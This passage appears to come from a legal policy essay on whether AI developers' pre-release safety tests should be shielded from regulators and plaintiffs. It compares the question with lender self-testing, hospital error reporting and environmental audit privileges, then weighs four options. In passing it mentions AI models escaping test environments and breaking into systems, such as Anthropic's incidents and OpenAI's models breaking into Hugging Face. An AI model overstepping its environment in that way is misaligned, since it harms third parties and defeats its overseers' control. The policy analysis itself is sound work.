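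The most awkward decision for an AI developer in California is *Dowling v. American Hawaiian Cruises* (1992), in which the Ninth Circuit ordered a shipping company to disclose its safety committee's minutes to an injured sailor. The judges reasoned that companies carry out routine safety reviews anyway because accidents are expensive, so disclosure would not end them. Testing every model before release is also a routine safety review, so a developer would have to argue that a hacking exercise costs more than a deck inspection, is more open-ended, and is easier to stop doing.

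### Lenders that test themselves

Congress was more willing than the courts to protect self-testing. *Fair Lending* (1996), a report by Congress's audit office, the GAO, recommended reducing the legal risk for lenders who test themselves for discrimination in good faith and correct what they find. Congress created a privilege for them within two months. Such a lender can now, for example, send pairs of fictitious applicants of different races to ask for the same mortgage, and can withhold the results from regulators enforcing federal fair-lending law and from applicants suing under it.

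The conditions are strict. CFPB's *§ 1002.15 Incentives for self-testing and self-correction*, the current rule of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, sets them out:

- The test must be voluntary, so a test that any authority requires gets no protection.
- It must create new information. Loan files stay open, and so does a statistical analysis of them.
- If the results show that a violation probably occurred, the lender must correct its cause and effects in good time.
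- The lender may have to reveal that it ran a test, and its dates, method and scope.

The US Code's *Incentives for self-testing and self-correction* (2021) lets a judge read the results in private if the lender and the regulator disagree about whether the lender has done enough to fix the problem. The lender's own opinion is not conclusive. The lender loses the privilege if it voluntarily releases any part of the results to an agency, an applicant or the public, or if it uses them as a defence. An agency can also use the results to set a penalty after someone has proved a violation or the lender has admitted one.

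The privilege does not seem to have produced much testing. In 2009 Federal Reserve officials told GAO that few lenders tested in this way. One explanation is that the protection was too narrow. BankersOnline, a trade site, complained of the final rules that "the harbor is small and the entrance is very narrow". Another is that lawsuits had never been the main obstacle. The agencies had found such tests expensive when they tried them, because testers need training and two people rarely ask a loan officer quite the same questions. Without a count of tests before and after 1996, nobody can separate the two explanations, but neither gives much reason to expect that a privilege would lead to a large amount of AI testing. Officials also said the privilege could limit their use of lenders' results in examinations.

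The analogy also fails for unreleased models. A regulator who cannot see a lender's test can still look for discrimination in the lender's loan files, but an unreleased model has no equivalent of loan files, and every evaluation of it creates new information. Limiting the privilege to tests that create new information keeps most of a bank's evidence open to regulators, but it would keep almost nothing open at an AI company.

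### Hospitals that report mistakes

The Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005 protects hospitals' reports of errors but not the underlying records. Hospitals voluntarily send these reports to outside patient safety organisations, which pool them, look for patterns and advise the hospitals. The Act makes the reports privileged, along with any analysis the hospital does for this reporting. The US health department's guidance, *Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005* (2016), explains that the privilege does not cover medical records, other original records, or anything that a law requires the hospital to keep. An equipment maintenance log, for example, is not privileged. A new account of how the equipment failed, written only for the safety organisation, can be protected, though people who saw the failure can still testify about it.

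HHS reported that some hospitals tried to exploit this protection by keeping legally required records only inside the protected system and then refusing to hand them over. Others put a copy into the system and destroyed the original. HHS answered that a required record is not privileged, no matter where the hospital keeps it, and that a protected copy loses its protection if it becomes the only one. It told hospitals to maintain at least two separate systems.

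The boundary has since become less clear. Tara Loux, a doctor, sued her former employers in Florida for discrimination, and a trial judge ordered them to produce their quality files because they had not kept the files solely for reporting to a safety organisation. In 2024 the Eleventh Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Florida, found no support for a "sole purpose" requirement. Katten's *11th Circuit rejects sole purpose argument as basis for denying privilege protections* quotes the judges as saying it does not matter whether a hospital used the documents for several purposes. A law meant to help doctors learn from errors can keep evidence from a doctor who says her employer mistreated her. An engineer whom an AI company fired after a safety complaint could face the same obstacle.

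*The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), by the HHS inspector general, concluded that the programme had helped some hospitals but "has fallen short" as a way of learning nationally. Some hospitals still hesitate to share data because they are unsure of the legal protection, which slightly supports the candour premise. But much of the trouble was more mundane. In 2019 the inspector general found that 31 of the 74 safety organisations could not contribute to the national database because they did not use its standard format.

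The most useful evidence is about why mistakes go unrecorded. OR Manager (2025), a trade publication, reports that the inspector general checked a sample of patients from October 2018 and found that hospitals had missed 49% of the events that harmed these patients. Of the staff asked about the missed events, 46% had not recognised them as reportable harm, 20% could not distinguish them from the patient's illness, and 16% had no procedure for reporting them. The listed reasons do not include fear of lawsuits, though people may be reluctant to give that reason. An AI company can miss an incident in the same way. Anthropic's first search overlooked one of its four incidents, and a clearer definition of an escape would probably have helped more than a privilege.

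### Factories that audit themselves

In environmental law, the states and the federal government openly disagreed about whether to protect companies' audits of their own compliance. Oregon passed the first audit privilege in 1993, and more than twenty states followed with a privilege, immunity from penalties, or both. Typically, a company could withhold its audit report unless a law required the document, the company claimed the privilege fraudulently, or it had not promptly corrected the violations it found.

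The federal Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) objected to state laws that made companies' environmental audits privileged. In its 1995 policy on audits, it argued that these privileges encourage secrecy, cause litigation over what they cover and can hide evidence of crimes, and that many companies were auditing without them. The agency had some leverage because states need its approval to run federal pollution programmes, and Texas narrowed its law in 1997.

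The EPA offers lower penalties instead of secrecy. To qualify, a company that finds a violation through regular audits must tell the agency within 21 days, normally correct the problem within 60, and take steps to prevent another. The EPA then waives the part of the fine that reflects how serious the violation was, but can still recover any money the company saved by breaking the law. Repeat violations and those that caused serious actual harm do not qualify. The agency also promises not to routinely request audit reports to start investigations.

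A 1998 survey for the National Conference of State Legislatures found no significant difference in auditing between states with these laws and states without them. This is evidence against the premise that privilege encourages candour, but it is not decisive. A state privilege did not bind federal investigators, so a cautious company in Oregon still had reason to worry about what it wrote.

### Four options for AI

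The best-known proposals for AI would protect outside researchers and auditors. Longpre and colleagues want developers to promise not to sue or suspend outside researchers who test models in good faith. Brundage and colleagues support similar protection for auditors, provided that the auditors follow good practice and someone remains responsible for harm within the scope of an audit. They are wary of shielding developers from liability and warn against giving companies "something for nothing", such as broad protection in return for a shallow audit. Neither proposal would let a developer withhold its own tests.

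The options in the table are inferred from the older schemes and were not proposed by these researchers. "Open" means regulators and plaintiffs can both demand the document, and "ordinary rules" means the country's existing privilege rules apply.

| Option | A: raw logs | B: testing firm's report | C and D: law firm's letter and its copy | E: in-house lawyer's notes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No privilege for tests that a law requires | Open | Open if the company uses the test to meet a legal duty; otherwise ordinary rules | Ordinary rules | Ordinary rules |
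| Regulator may read the results, but private plaintiffs may not use them | Open | Regulator only | Ordinary rules | Ordinary rules |
| Protection only after reporting and repair | Open | Closed to plaintiffs once the company has reported the escape and fixed the cause; otherwise open | Ordinary rules | Ordinary rules |
| Facts and legal advice in separate documents | Open | Results open; answers to the lawyers' own questions under ordinary rules | Ordinary rules, but the letter may not hold the only account of the facts | Engineering notes open; legal advice under ordinary rules |

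Refusing privilege for required tests has the firmest basis, since the lenders' and hospitals' rules already do so. The candour premise does not apply to whether a company runs a required test, although it may still apply to how frankly the company writes it up. In Europe, this would go a little further than the AI Act, which requires developers to document their results but does not clearly give regulators access to the full report. In the United States, it would achieve little until a law required specific tests. A developer could also run the minimum test for the regulator and a more searching one for its lawyers, so the legal duty would have to cover every test the company relies on in deciding to release a model.

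A law that let the regulator read B but kept B out of private lawsuits would solve the problem that *Pacific Pictures* creates for a company willing to cooperate. American law already does something similar for air crashes. Nobody may use the National Transportation Safety Board's reports on the cause of an accident in a suit for damages, but its investigators' factual reports are available. Such a law would make suing harder for victims. Hugging Face, which OpenAI's models broke into, could still demand the logs, but would have to pay experts to work out from thousands of transcripts what the testing firm had already explained in B. The law would be easier to justify if it protected only voluntary tests and the testers' opinions. It would not remove a developer's fear of the regulator, which can also sue.

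Protection that depends on repair is difficult to administer, even if it sounds fairest, because someone has to decide whether the company has fixed the right thing. After Anthropic's break-ins, correcting the test environment would have looked like a complete repair until the company concluded that its models were also at fault. The lenders' rule lets a judge review the repair, but few judges could tell whether retraining had fixed a model. The EPA's version handles mistakes better because it rewards reporting and repair with a smaller fine, so the regulator keeps the evidence and can return to it if the first diagnosis turns out to be wrong.

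Keeping facts and advice in separate documents would be the least burdensome option, and the case for it doesn't depend on the disputed premise about candour. Eichen and colleagues' two-track method also separates facts from advice, but a company that uses it to protect itself has no duty to make the engineers' file complete. The law would have to require a full factual record of every run, including runs that a lawyer ordered. That would reverse the result in *Mobley* for AI safety tests. The law would also need HHS's rule about copies, so that a log loses any protection if the law firm holds the only remaining copy.

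The duty fits test results much better than it fits Document E, which mixes legal advice with engineering and commercial views. Having the lawyer separate these notes afterwards would mean trusting the lawyer to decide which parts the regulator sees. Requiring the engineers to keep their own minutes would be more practical.
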